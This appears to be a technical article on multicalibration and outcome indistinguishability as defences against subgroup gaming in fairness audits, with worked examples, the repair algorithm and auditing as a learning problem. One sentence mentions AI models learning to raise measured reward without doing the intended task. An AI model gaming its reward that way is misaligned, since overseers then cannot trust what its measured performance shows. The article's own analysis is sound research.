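# Multicalibration and Outcome Indistinguishability as Defences Against Subgroup Gaming

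## How can a predictor look fair and still fail a subgroup?

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are two standards for judging algorithms that estimate probabilities about people, such as the chance that a borrower will repay, a patient has a disease or a defendant will reoffend. An ordinary check tests whether these forecasts are right on average, over everybody or over a few demographic groups. The two newer standards require forecasts to pass every test in a large collection, because a few tests can miss errors. Computer scientists introduced multicalibration in 2017 out of concern about discrimination, and outcome indistinguishability followed in 2021. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have since used these ideas in learning theory, pseudorandomness and complexity theory.

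### Scores, calibration and the usual audit

A predictor is a function p that gives each individual x a score p(x), the predicted probability that a yes/no outcome y will occur. We observe only the outcome, not the true probability, so one case is weak evidence of whether a score is accurate. A loan applicant with a 0.8 predicted probability of repaying who defaults may be one of the two in ten expected to default. Any check of a predictor therefore has to pool the outcomes of many people.

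A predictor is calibrated if, among the individuals given each score v, a fraction v have the outcome. In symbols, E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every v that the predictor uses. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Accuracy in expectation is a weaker condition that requires only the overall averages to agree, E[y] = E[p(x)]. Neither condition requires the predictor to sort people finely. A predictor that gives everyone the population's average rate is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for telling people apart.

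Fairness audits usually apply this kind of check to a few groups, defined by one or two legally or ethically protected attributes such as race and sex. The auditor computes a statistic for each group and compares the results. Statistical parity requires that the groups receive positive decisions at equal rates. Other criteria compare false positive rates (the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm flags anyway) or calibration within each group. The choice of criterion can determine whether an algorithm passes. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. The tool's developers answered that its predictive values, meaning how often its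 positive and negative labels are correct, were equal across race. When groups reoffend at different rates, no algorithm can in general satisfy both criteria.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which it based on calibration instead of error rates. To see why, suppose an algorithm forecasts a 0.8 chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and a 0.2 chance for each of ten days in another, and it then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts could hardly be better, but an audit that compares errors among days with the same outcome would fail them, because the sunny days in the first city had much higher forecasts of rain than the sunny days in the second. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so it seems unreasonable to judge the forecaster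 by a comparison that depends on knowing the outcome.

### Four cells

In a hypothetical population with two binary attributes, A and B, each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the people. The outcome occurs at a rate of 0.6 where A equals B and 0.4 where they differ. A predictor gives everybody a score of 0.5.

| Group | Share of population | Outcome rate | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
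| Everyone | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A = 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A = 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B = 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B = 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 25% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 too low |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 25% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 too high |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 25% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 too high |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 25% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 too low |

The predictor gives everyone a score of 0.5, so it is calibrated within a group if the group's outcome rate is 0.5. This holds exactly for the population and for all four single-attribute groups. Out of 1,000 people, 500 have A = 1. The scores imply 250 outcomes among them, and 250 occur, 150 in the cell with B = 1 and 100 in the cell with B = 0. The errors in the two cells cancel, and the same happens when the auditor groups people by B. Yet no one's score matches the outcome rate in their cell. If y stands for repayment and a lender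 approves only applicants with a score of at least 0.55, the lender rejects everyone, including 500 people who would repay at a rate of 0.6.

Calibration can expose errors that group averages hide. Suppose a predictor gives a score of 0.4 where A equals B and 0.6 where they differ, which is the wrong way round and off by 0.2 in every cell. Its average score still matches the average outcome in all five of the larger groups, but it is not calibrated, because only 40% of the people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome. It would pass under the looser definition in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which requires only that the same score go with the same outcome rate in every group. The paper points out that a score can run exactly opposite to true risk and still meet this definition. The constant predictor is harder to catch because it is calibrated in both senses on the short list of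 groups.

### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named the general problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix a result. A classifier commits fairness gerrymandering when it appears fair on each group in the audit but badly violates the same criterion on combinations of those groups. The paper's example concerns decisions instead of scores. Race and gender are independent, each with two equally common values, and the classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each audited group (men, women, black people and white people), so it satisfies statistical parity on each attribute, but it accepts no black women or white men. If the true labels are coin flips unrelated to either attribute, the false positive rate is also 50% in each of the four groups, but it is 100% for black men and white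 women and 0% for black women and white men.

Kearns and colleagues call the problem "intentional or inadvertent", and the inadvertent kind can arise from training itself, not only by chance. A procedure that minimises error subject to equal treatment of a few coarse groups does nothing to prevent inequality elsewhere, so any inequality that improves accuracy can shift to combinations of those groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) looked for this in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, using four real datasets on violent crime in American communities, bar exam results, student performance and income. They trained linear classifiers to equalise false positive rates across groups defined by single protected attributes, then searched for unequal treatment across a much larger family of subgroups, defined by thresholds on weighted combinations of those attributes.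 On three of the four datasets, these classifiers were much less fair to subgroups than classifiers trained with subgroup fairness as a constraint. On the student data, tightening the single-attribute constraint had no consistent effect on subgroup fairness. On the bar exam data, by contrast, fairness on single attributes produced subgroup fairness almost automatically. The datasets are small, with 396 to 2,053 records, and the experiments measured fairness on the same records they used for training, but they do establish that the problem in the toy example also occurs in real data.

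It is less clear how common the counterparts are. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 13 open language models, which answered questionnaires about 10,000 synthetic Indian personas with six identity attributes. Audits of language models often report a distinct bias against a combination of identities when it fares worse than each identity alone. Two separate biases that add up also meet that standard, and it produced an average of 66 false alarms per dataset on synthetic data with no interaction between attributes. When Rahul and colleagues instead compared each pair of identities with the sum of its separate effects, about 3.0% of 738 pairs showed a real interaction. The strongest pairing in every model was gender identity and sexual orientation.

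In the four cells, neither A nor B has any effect alone, so the whole failure is interaction, which a single-attribute audit cannot detect. Additive bias would already show up on the short list. If interactions are generally as rare as in those 13 models, a short list misses less than the toy example suggests. I would not rely on that too heavily, because the audit measured what models attribute to imagined people, and nobody had trained those models to pass a single-attribute check. The earlier experiments found large gaps in models that had been trained to pass one.

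Someone who wants to discriminate can use the same structure and still pass the audit. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) warns that parity for a group does not carry over to its subsets, and that people can exploit this maliciously. In one of its examples, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, but pay less attention to whether the best minority candidates are among them. Calibration can be exploited in a similar way. A lender can give every member of a group the group's average score, which, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note, is perfectly calibrated over the group and hurts the members who would repay. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) likens such scores to redlining, in which lenders used only coarse information, usually the neighbourhood, to refuse loans to well-qualified minorities. It also reports no evidence that organisations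 have deliberately left out relevant information when building risk scores, so, at least in 2017, deliberate discrimination through calibrated scores had been shown to be possible but was largely undocumented in practice.

A builder can also manipulate the audit without changing the model. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes adding or removing sensitive attributes in the analysis, or trying different fairness definitions, until the system looks fair to outsiders. It demonstrates both methods on real datasets.

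### Why a short list invites gaming

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the modern version as optimisation breaking the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Only one of the paper's four variants requires an adversary, an agent with other goals who causes the break.

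A fairness audit is meant to ensure that a predictor misjudges no identifiable set of people, but it uses a clean result on the listed groups as a proxy. With d yes/no attributes there are 2^d cells, and correct averages on every single-attribute group impose only d + 1 independent conditions on the errors in those cells. For two attributes, that leaves one undetected pattern of error, the one in the table. For ten attributes, there are 1,024 cells and 11 conditions, which leaves 1,013 independent patterns of error undetected. An optimiser that gains from any of these patterns can exploit it without worsening its audit result.

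Lengthening the list helps only up to a point. With a third attribute, C, the outcome rate could be 0.6 when an even number of the three attributes equal 1, and 0.4 otherwise. The constant score of 0.5 would then pass on every group defined by one or two attributes, but it would be off by 0.1 in all eight cells.

### The bounded auditor

No imperfect classifier can be fair to every possible subgroup. Kearns and colleagues (2017) point out that it is always unfair to the set of people it misclassifies, though that set can be identified only after seeing the results. Suppose an auditor looks at the outcomes and finds a set of people who did better than their scores predicted. The learning algorithm may have neglected them, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish these cases by asking whether an efficient computation could have identified the set from the data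 at hand. If so, the predictor should have been calibrated on it.

A bounded auditor is a person or algorithm that searches a fixed class of tests, where a limit on computation determines what the class contains. The class might hold every combination of up to four attributes, or every decision tree below a certain depth. Its subgroups can overlap, and they need not mention a protected attribute. Multicalibration is, roughly, calibration on every subgroup in such a class. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a multicalibrated score as one that "means the same thing" whichever groups a person belongs to. It also connects multicalibration to cryptography and the theory of pseudorandomness, where a sequence counts as random enough if no test of limited power can tell it from a truly random one. In the four-cell example, an auditor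 whose class includes pairs of attributes finds the cell A = 1, B = 1 and rejects the constant predictor, which an auditor limited to single attributes will never do.

Auditing a predictor over a large class of subgroups is limited more by computation than by data. The sample needed to estimate rates for all 2^d combinations of d attributes grows only in proportion to d, but finding the worst subgroup among them is hard. Kearns and colleagues (2017) prove that this search is equivalent to a standard learning problem, finding a rule that beats chance on noisy labels, and that in the worst case no efficient algorithm solves it, even for simple classes. Their audits work on real data because ordinary learning methods often do well on such problems in practice. But a method without guarantees can miss a violation, so the unfairness it finds is a lower bound on the unfairness that exists.

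The bounded auditor replaces a short list of tests that a builder can easily satisfy with a very large one that is still limited in power. Does passing the larger class of tests still mean as much when someone has a reason to defeat it? The pressure may come from people who act on the predictions, people who change their own data to get a better score, or a model more capable than its auditor. The same question arises in training AI systems, where a model can learn to raise its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A large class of tests might or might not be a better training target than a single number.

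## What does multicalibration require, and how is it achieved?

A bounded auditor looks for a test that the predictor fails, so the definition has to say what a test is and what counts as failing it. A test is a function c that takes an individual x and the score p(x) and returns a number between −1 and 1. The auditor multiplies each person's error, y − p(x), by the test's value for that person and averages the products over the population. This average is the test's discrepancy. A predictor passes a class of tests at tolerance ε if every test c in the class satisfies

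|E[c(x, p(x)) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ ε.

Suppose a test equals 1 for women over 60 and 0 for everyone else. Its discrepancy is the average error among women over 60, multiplied by their share of the population.

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced multicalibration in a paper first released in 2017 and published in 2018. The idea of checking forecasts on many subsets is older. Garg, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, trace it to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who proposed in 1985 that a sequence of forecasts should be calibrated on every subsequence that a computer could pick out. Any two forecasting methods that meet this standard must eventually agree. Multicalibration uses a limited class of tests, so two quite different predictors can both pass. In the four-cell example, the constant score of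 0.5 and the true probabilities both pass when the auditor looks at one attribute at a time.

### Three requirements

Multiaccuracy, calibrated multiaccuracy and multicalibration all take the form of the inequality above. They differ in what the tests can depend on.

In multiaccuracy, each test c(x) depends only on the individual x. When the tests identify groups, the average prediction must match the average outcome in each group.

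Calibrated multiaccuracy combines multiaccuracy with tests that depend only on the score. These tests have the form w(p(x)), where w can be any function with values between −1 and 1, and together they require ordinary calibration over the whole population. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this combination.

Multicalibration uses tests of the form c(x) · w(p(x)), so a test can be restricted to women over 60 with a score of 0.3. With zero tolerance, passing all these tests is equivalent to a condition that Garg and colleagues write as E[c(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v] = 0, for every score v and every c in the class. The products enforce this condition because the auditor can choose w to keep errors from cancelling. If outcomes in a group run above the score for some scores and below it for others, a w that equals 1 at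 the scores that are too low and −1 at the scores that are too high makes the errors add up.

A multicalibrated predictor is always multiaccurate, because w can equal 1 everywhere. It is also calibrated overall if the class contains the test that equals 1 for everyone. But a multiaccurate predictor need not be multicalibrated. For example, the predictor that swapped the four cells' scores of 0.4 and 0.6 was multiaccurate on the single-attribute groups but failed an ordinary calibration check.

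The predictor in the table below also passes that check. Groups G and H are the same size, and half of each group gets each score.

| Group | Share of population | Score | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 25% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| G | 25% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| H | 25% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| H | 25% | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Of the 1,000 people, 500 have a score of 0.4, and 200 of them (125 from G and 75 from H) have the outcome, which is 40%. Of the 500 with a score of 0.6, 300 have the outcome, which is 60%. The predictor is therefore calibrated overall. It is also multiaccurate on G and H, because the average score and the outcome rate are both 0.5 in each group. But in G the score carries no information about the outcome. A lender who approves applicants with a score of at least 0.55 would accept half of G and reject the rest, although both halves repay at the same rate. A test that equals 1 for members of G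 with a score of 0.4, −1 for members of G with a score of 0.6, and 0 for everyone in H has a discrepancy of 0.05. The predictor satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy exactly but fails multicalibration at any tolerance below 0.05. Gopalan and colleagues (2022) leave open whether calibrated multiaccuracy keeps any of the fairness properties that make multicalibration attractive. The table shows that it does not keep calibration within groups.

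### What the tolerance lets through

The discrepancy is averaged over the whole population, so it is small for small groups. If a group is 2% of the population and its scores are too low by 0.3 on average, its discrepancy is 0.006, and the predictor passes at a tolerance of 0.01.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring error relative to the size of the group. In their definition, a predictor is α-calibrated on a group if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of its members, the average true probability among the remaining people with each score v is within α of v. They require this only for groups above a minimum share of the population, γ. They chose relative error to prevent a predictor from gaming the definition by spreading a group over many distinct scores, with only a few people at each. If the definition allowed a fixed amount of total error at each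 score, such a predictor would never exceed it, and the guarantee would mean almost nothing. Casacuberta and colleagues prevent the same trick by adding up the absolute errors across all scores before comparing the total with the tolerance.

A large error can still go undetected when it is spread across many small groups. In a construction by Dwork and colleagues, applied here to 100 scores, a calibrated predictor assigns each score from 0.01 to 1.00 equally often. For each score, the class contains one group, the people with that score who will have the outcome. Together these groups make up just over half the population, and their average score is only about 0.67 even though everyone in them has the outcome. But no group exceeds 1% of the population, so no group's discrepancy exceeds 0.0025.

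Dwork and colleagues also define strict multicalibration, which takes the worst group's error at each score and averages these errors over the scores. The predictor in this example has a strict error of about 1/3. They prove that rounding the scores to a short list of values turns multicalibration into strict multicalibration at a looser tolerance. With ten values, the strict error in this example falls to at most 0.1. But rounding moves each score by at most 0.05, so the people in the small groups are about as badly misjudged as before. The strict error falls because each group now shares its score with roughly ten times as many people. Readers of a multicalibration guarantee therefore need to know both the tolerance and the size of the smallest group that matters to them.

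### Search, shift, repeat

The learning algorithm can start from any predictor, including one that gives everybody a score of 0.5. It repeats the following steps.

1. Search the class for a test whose discrepancy is larger than ε or smaller than −ε.
2. If there is no such test, stop and output the current predictor.
3. If the discrepancy is positive, add ε · c(x, p(x)) to each person's score. If it is negative, subtract the same amount. Reset any score below 0 to 0 and any score above 1 to 1.

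If the algorithm stops, the predictor passes every test, because step 2 allows no other result. What needs proof is that it stops. The proof uses the true probabilities, written p*(x), although the algorithm never sees them. Among people who look the same to the algorithm, outcomes average p*(x), so a test's discrepancy equals E[c · (p* − p)]. Suppose this is larger than ε. After the shift, the average squared distance between the predictor and the true probabilities is

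E[(p* − p − εc)²] = E[(p* − p)²] − 2ε · E[c · (p* − p)] + ε² · E[c²].

The middle term lowers the distance by more than 2ε², because the discrepancy is larger than ε. The last term adds back at most ε², because c lies between −1 and 1, so its square is at most 1. Each repair therefore lowers the squared distance by at least ε². Resetting scores to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the distance, since the true probabilities lie in that range. The same argument applies to a negative discrepancy, with the signs reversed.

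The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 1/ε² repairs. If every score starts at 0.5, the squared distance starts at no more than 0.25, and the limit is a quarter of that, or 25 repairs at a tolerance of 0.1 and 2,500 at a tolerance of 0.01.

This limit does not depend on the number of tests in the class or on how the true probabilities arise. It holds even if an adversary chooses them or they follow a rule too complicated for any computer to learn. The final predictor is the starting score plus a short list of shifts, each computed with one test. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can therefore prove that there is always a multicalibrated predictor only moderately more complex than the tests. They credit the algorithm for multiaccuracy to a 2009 result in complexity theory.

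The proof also holds when groups overlap. A 65-year-old woman belongs to the group of women and to the group of people over 60, and a repair for one group can spoil an earlier repair for the other, so the algorithm may have to return to the first group. It cannot go back and forth forever, because every repair uses up part of the same limited distance. The tests also do not have to mention sensitive attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count this as a legal advantage, since singling out people by such an attribute for special treatment can be unlawful in some contexts.

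### The extra work for multicalibration

Calibration within groups makes the algorithm harder to run, because each repair changes the scores and therefore who belongs to a set such as "women with a score of 0.3". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore sort scores into narrow intervals of width λ. They skip any combination of group and interval with too few people, and finally give everyone in an interval the same score.

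The smallest combination the algorithm repairs contains a share αλγ of the population. With α, λ and γ all equal to 0.1, that is one person in a thousand. Correcting an error of about 0.1 for so few people lowers the squared distance by only about 0.00001, so the algorithm might need on the order of 100,000 repairs. Multiaccuracy at the same settings might need on the order of 1,000. Both figures are worst-case limits that leave out constant factors, and an actual run may need far fewer repairs.

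The changing sets also create a statistical problem. The algorithm chooses each check based on what it has already learned from the data, so it could fit accidents of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit how much it learns from each check. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a set of people. If this is close to the outcome rate in the sample, it learns only that the prediction is close enough. Otherwise, it receives a slightly noisy corrected value. They build these replies with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect an answer. As a result, the guarantee also holds for people outside the sample, but the method needs more data, as a later section explains.

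Calibrated multiaccuracy avoids most of this work. Gopalan and colleagues (2022) alternate between repairing multiaccuracy and recalibrating, which replaces each score with the outcome rate among the people who received it. Both steps lower the same squared distance, so adding calibration barely changes the limit on the number of steps.

### One repair on the four cells

In the four-cell population, the outcome rate is 0.6 where A equals B and 0.4 where they differ, and every score is 0.5. One test equals 1 where A equals B and −1 where they differ. Each of these groups is half the population, and the average error is 0.1 in the first and −0.1 in the second, so the discrepancy is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.1.

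If the tolerance is 0.05, the predictor fails. The algorithm can shift scores by the full discrepancy instead of by ε, and by the same algebra the squared distance then falls by at least the square of the discrepancy. One such step moves the scores to the true rates of 0.6 where A equals B and 0.4 where they differ. The lender with a cut-off of 0.55, who had rejected everybody, now approves the half of applicants for whom A equals B.

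The auditor can verify the improvement without knowing the true probabilities. The expected squared error against actual outcomes, E[(y − p)²], is 0.25 when every score is 0.5. After the repair it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 in every cell. The drop of 0.01 equals both the square of the discrepancy and the drop in squared distance to the true probabilities, which goes from 0.01 to 0. The remaining 0.24 comes from chance, and no predictor that sees only A and B could remove it.

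With the smaller fixed step of 0.05, the scores would move to 0.55 and 0.45. The discrepancy would then be exactly 0.05, so the algorithm would stop with every score still off by 0.05. Passing guarantees only that a predictor's error on each test is within the tolerance.

With tests that equal 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it takes two repairs to reach the same scores. The first raises the scores to 0.6 where A equals B, which reduces the expected squared error to 0.245. The second lowers the scores in the other two cells, which reduces the error to 0.24.

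### Auditing is a learning problem

The limit on repairs assumes that the algorithm can find a violated test whenever one exists. It can check a short list of tests one by one, but a rich class may be too large for that.

Like the search by Kearns and colleagues for the worst-treated subgroup, this search is a learning problem, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to set it up. The auditor labels each person with their error, y − p(x), and looks for a rule that predicts these labels. Any test in the class with a large discrepancy already predicts them to some degree. The auditor needs an algorithm called a weak agnostic learner. Given labelled examples, it returns a rule that does at least slightly better than chance whenever some rule in the class does clearly better than chance. It is "weak" because a slight advantage is enough, and "agnostic" because it does not assume that any rule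 in the class explains the labels well. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that amounts to requiring the learner to find a rule that gets 51% of the labels right if some rule in the class gets 70% right.

The learner can return a rule from outside the class. Any rule that correlates with the errors can serve as the test in step 3, because the proof uses only that correlation and the limits of −1 and 1.

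A regression can do the same job. Garg and colleagues describe a result, proved by other researchers in 2023, for classes whose models can be rescaled and shifted by a constant, such as linear functions. A predictor is multicalibrated exactly when, among the people with each score v, no model in the class predicts the outcome with a lower squared error than the constant v. An auditor can therefore fit a model to the outcomes of people with the same score and check whether its squared error is lower than the score's. In the four cells everyone has a score of 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. A model that includes the interaction between A and B has an expected squared error of 0.24, so the predictor fails the audit.

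For multiaccuracy, an ordinary statistical method can replace the repeated search. Gopalan and colleagues (2022) prove that regression with an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the size of each weight, produces a multiaccurate predictor. The reason is simple for logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no outcomes, when the tests are its input variables. A small change in a test's weight can improve the fit in proportion to that test's discrepancy, and it raises the penalty by at most α times the size of the change. Once the model is fitted, no small change can improve the fit by more than it raises the penalty, so no discrepancy can exceed α. A lender that already uses logistic regression with this penalty therefore has a predictor that is multiaccurate for every variable in the model.

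The best known upper bound on the number of calls to the learner is higher for multicalibration than for multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues (2022) compare these bounds in terms of σ, the correlation with the labels that the learner guarantees when it succeeds. The bound grows in proportion to 1/σ² for multiaccuracy and calibrated multiaccuracy, and to 1/(α²σ⁴) for multicalibration. With σ and α both at 0.1, these come to 100 and 1,000,000, before constant factors. Because these are upper bounds, a better algorithm for multicalibration could narrow the gap.

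Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the reverse, that an algorithm for producing multicalibrated predictors for a class can be used to build a weak agnostic learner for it. If a rule in the class correlates with some set of labels, a predictor that is multicalibrated for those labels must reflect the correlation, so the sign of its prediction is a rule that beats chance. Multicalibration and weak agnostic learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

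An audit can therefore find only the errors that its learner can detect, which depends partly on the class of tests the learner uses. A linear regression on A and B detects no error in the constant score in the four cells, because the discrepancy is zero for A, for B and for the constant test, and so for every weighted sum of them. The test that exposes the error is the product (2A − 1)(2B − 1), which is not a weighted sum of A, B and the constant.

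Even with a larger class, the learner may fail to find a test that the class contains. An auditor might switch to small decision trees because a tree that splits on A and then on B can represent the product. But common methods for growing trees add one split at a time and keep a split only if it improves the fit. Splitting on A leaves an outcome rate of 0.5 on both sides, and so does splitting on B. A method that stops when no single split helps would return a tree with no splits, and the auditor would pass the predictor even though the class contains a test with a discrepancy of 0.1.

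## What does outcome indistinguishability add, and how much must an auditor see?

A multicalibrated predictor's scores are calibrated within groups, but people usually read a score as a statement about one person. A patient told that she has a 70% chance of living five more years will either live that long or not, and her outcome alone can't show whether the figure was right. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2021) instead compares real outcomes with simulated ones. Anyone who has the scores can simulate an outcome for each person x by drawing "yes" with probability p(x). The scores are good enough if no test in a chosen class can distinguish records with simulated outcomes from records with real ones.

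### Real files and simulated files

Dwork and colleagues call these tests distinguishers. A distinguisher A receives a person x and an outcome, and outputs 1 or 0. It may also have some access to the predictor. In one experiment the outcome is the real one, y. In the other it is a simulated one, ỹ, which equals 1 with probability p(x). The people come from the same population in both experiments, so only the outcomes differ. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers, at tolerance ε, if every A in the class satisfies

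|Pr[A(x, y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The p after the semicolon stands for whatever access to the predictor the distinguisher has. The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage.

In the earlier four-cell population, the outcome rate is 0.6 if the two attributes match and 0.4 if they differ, and everyone has a score of 0.5. A distinguisher can guess "yes" for people whose attributes match and "no" for the rest, and output 1 when the guess agrees with the outcome in the file. The guess agrees with 60% of real outcomes and 50% of simulated ones. The distinguisher's advantage is therefore 0.1, so the predictor fails at a tolerance of 0.05.

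A predictor passes if the distinguisher outputs 1 equally often on real and simulated files, however often that is. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, a distinguisher looks at many files at once, estimates the outcome rates in two sets of people, and outputs 0 with a probability equal to the gap between the rates. If the real gap is 0.3, it outputs 1 on 70% of its runs with real data, and should do the same with simulated data. If the predictor understates the gap, the distinguisher outputs 1 on more than 70% of its simulated runs, and the predictor fails.

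Research on forecasting problems like weather prediction has mostly used tests that a good forecast should pass as often as possible. Dwork and colleagues recount Sandroni's 2003 proof that, for any such test, some algorithm passes at least as often as the least successful forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An algorithm with no knowledge of the weather can therefore pass any test that all well-informed forecasters pass. A distinguisher sets a different standard because it compares the predictor with what actually happened, not with the worst case among possible worlds.

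### Probabilities that nobody can observe

One way to interpret a score is as the frequency of the outcome among people with the same characteristics. This works when the data describe people coarsely. If the data include a patient's whole genome or a borrower's browsing history, every person is unique and there is no group in which to count outcomes.

Even if each person has a true probability p*(x), we cannot tell from the records what it is, or even whether it lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a rule too complicated to work out fixed every outcome in advance, the records could be the same as if the outcomes were decided by coin flips.

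Dwork and colleagues therefore apply cryptography's standard for randomness to outcomes, and require only that no efficient algorithm can tell real outcomes from simulated ones. In their main illustration, half the population is certain to have the outcome and the other half certain not to, but no efficient algorithm can guess which half a person belongs to much better than chance. A pseudorandom function would produce such outcomes, since it computes each one from a secret key, and no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the results from coin flips.

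A predictor that gives everyone a score of 0.5 is then wrong by 0.5 about every person, yet no efficient distinguisher can expose it, because a distinguisher that did could be used to guess outcomes better than chance. One could run it on a person twice, once with the outcome "yes" and once with "no", and guess whichever outcome makes it output 1, tossing a coin if both runs agree. If the distinguisher outputs 1 more often on real files, this guess beats 50% by exactly the distinguisher's advantage. If it outputs 1 less often, the opposite guess does. So if the best efficient guess is right 50.1% of the time, no efficient distinguisher has an advantage above 0.001.

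Pseudorandomness normally replaces something random with something simple and deterministic that looks random. Outcome indistinguishability instead replaces a world that may be deterministic and complicated with a simple random model. Dwork and colleagues interpret the result to mean that one can build predictions that withstand very powerful scrutiny, but also an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will catch.

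Dwork and colleagues consider a stricter definition, prediction indistinguishability, which compares probabilities directly. The distinguisher receives a real outcome together with either the true probability or the predictor's score. They reject this definition because even a simple distinguisher makes it too demanding. This distinguisher outputs 0 with a probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the number it receives, and otherwise outputs 1. In the example above, it always outputs 1 when it receives the true probability, which is 0 or 1 and matches the outcome, but only half the time when it receives the score of 0.5. Whenever outcomes are certain in advance, passing this test at tolerance ε requires the scores to be within ε of the truth on average, which may be impossible. Nobody could run the test anyway, because the true probabilities are unknown.

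Whether a score of 0.5 is right in this example therefore depends on the observer's data and computing power. Someone who obtained the secret key could predict every outcome. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about ordinary data. A genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but does not determine whether they will repay a loan, so adding financial records could reveal errors that were undetectable before. The builder can then add distinguishers that use the new records and continue repairing the old predictor. These repairs must eventually end, for the same reason that the original repair algorithm stops.

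### What the medical board can look at

The strength of the guarantee depends on the class of distinguishers and on the information each has about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated survival outcomes and has to tell which it has.

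At the weakest level, the files show only patients and outcomes. At the next level, they also show the program's score for each patient. A board with query access can also ask for the program's score on any patient, including one who is not in the files, such as someone similar to the patient at hand. A board with code access can read the program itself.

Even seeing the scores makes a large difference to what a board can detect. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, but the program scores a random half of them 1 and the rest 0. In any reasonably simple group, about half the patients survive and about half have a score of 1, so a board that sees only outcomes finds nothing wrong. A board that also sees scores can count the files in which the outcome contradicts the score, which is about half of the real files and none of the simulated ones.

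The basic definition gives the distinguisher one file at a time, whereas a real board would read many. For distinguishers with query access, Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor that passes at tolerance ε/m on single files also passes at tolerance ε on batches of m files. The proof replaces real outcomes with simulated ones one file at a time, and each replacement changes the probability that the distinguisher outputs 1 by at most ε/m. A predictor that passes at 0.01 on single files is therefore guaranteed only a tolerance of 1 on batches of 100, which every predictor meets. To guarantee 0.05 on 100 files with this result, the single-file tolerance would have to be 0.0005.

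### The link with multicalibration

For a board that sees at most outcomes and scores, outcome indistinguishability turns out to be a familiar requirement. Consider one person with true probability p* and score p. With a real outcome, the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability

p* · A(x, p, 1) + (1 − p*) · A(x, p, 0).

With a simulated outcome, the same formula holds with p in place of p*. Subtracting one from the other leaves (p* − p) · [A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0)]. Now define

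c(x, p) = A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0).

Averaged over the population, the difference is E[c(x, p(x)) · (p*(x) − p(x))], which equals E[c(x, p(x)) · (y − p(x))]. This is the discrepancy of the test c, as defined in the previous section, and its absolute value is the distinguisher's advantage.

Any test c with values between −1 and 1 can also be converted into a distinguisher that outputs 1 with probability (1 + c)/2 if the outcome is 1 and (1 − c)/2 if it is 0. The first probability minus the second is c. Since every distinguisher corresponds to a test and vice versa, "test" refers to both from here on.

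If the board sees only outcomes, A does not depend on the score, so neither does c, and the requirement is multiaccuracy. If the board also sees scores, c can depend on both the person and the score, and the requirement is multicalibration, as long as the class can combine group membership with any function of the score. In the population with groups G and H, for example, the test that exposed the predictor becomes a distinguisher that outputs 1 for members of G with a score of 0.4 and outcome "yes", or a score of 0.6 and outcome "no". It outputs 1 on 25% of real files and 20% of simulated ones, a difference of 0.05, as before.

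The match is less exact when errors are measured relative to the size of each group, as in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' definition. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove in the full version of their paper that to guarantee an average error of at most α in every group that makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, the predictor has to pass the corresponding distinguishers at a tolerance of αγ. For an error of 0.1 in groups as small as 2% of the population, the tolerance is 0.002. The conversion leaves the complexity of the tests essentially unchanged.

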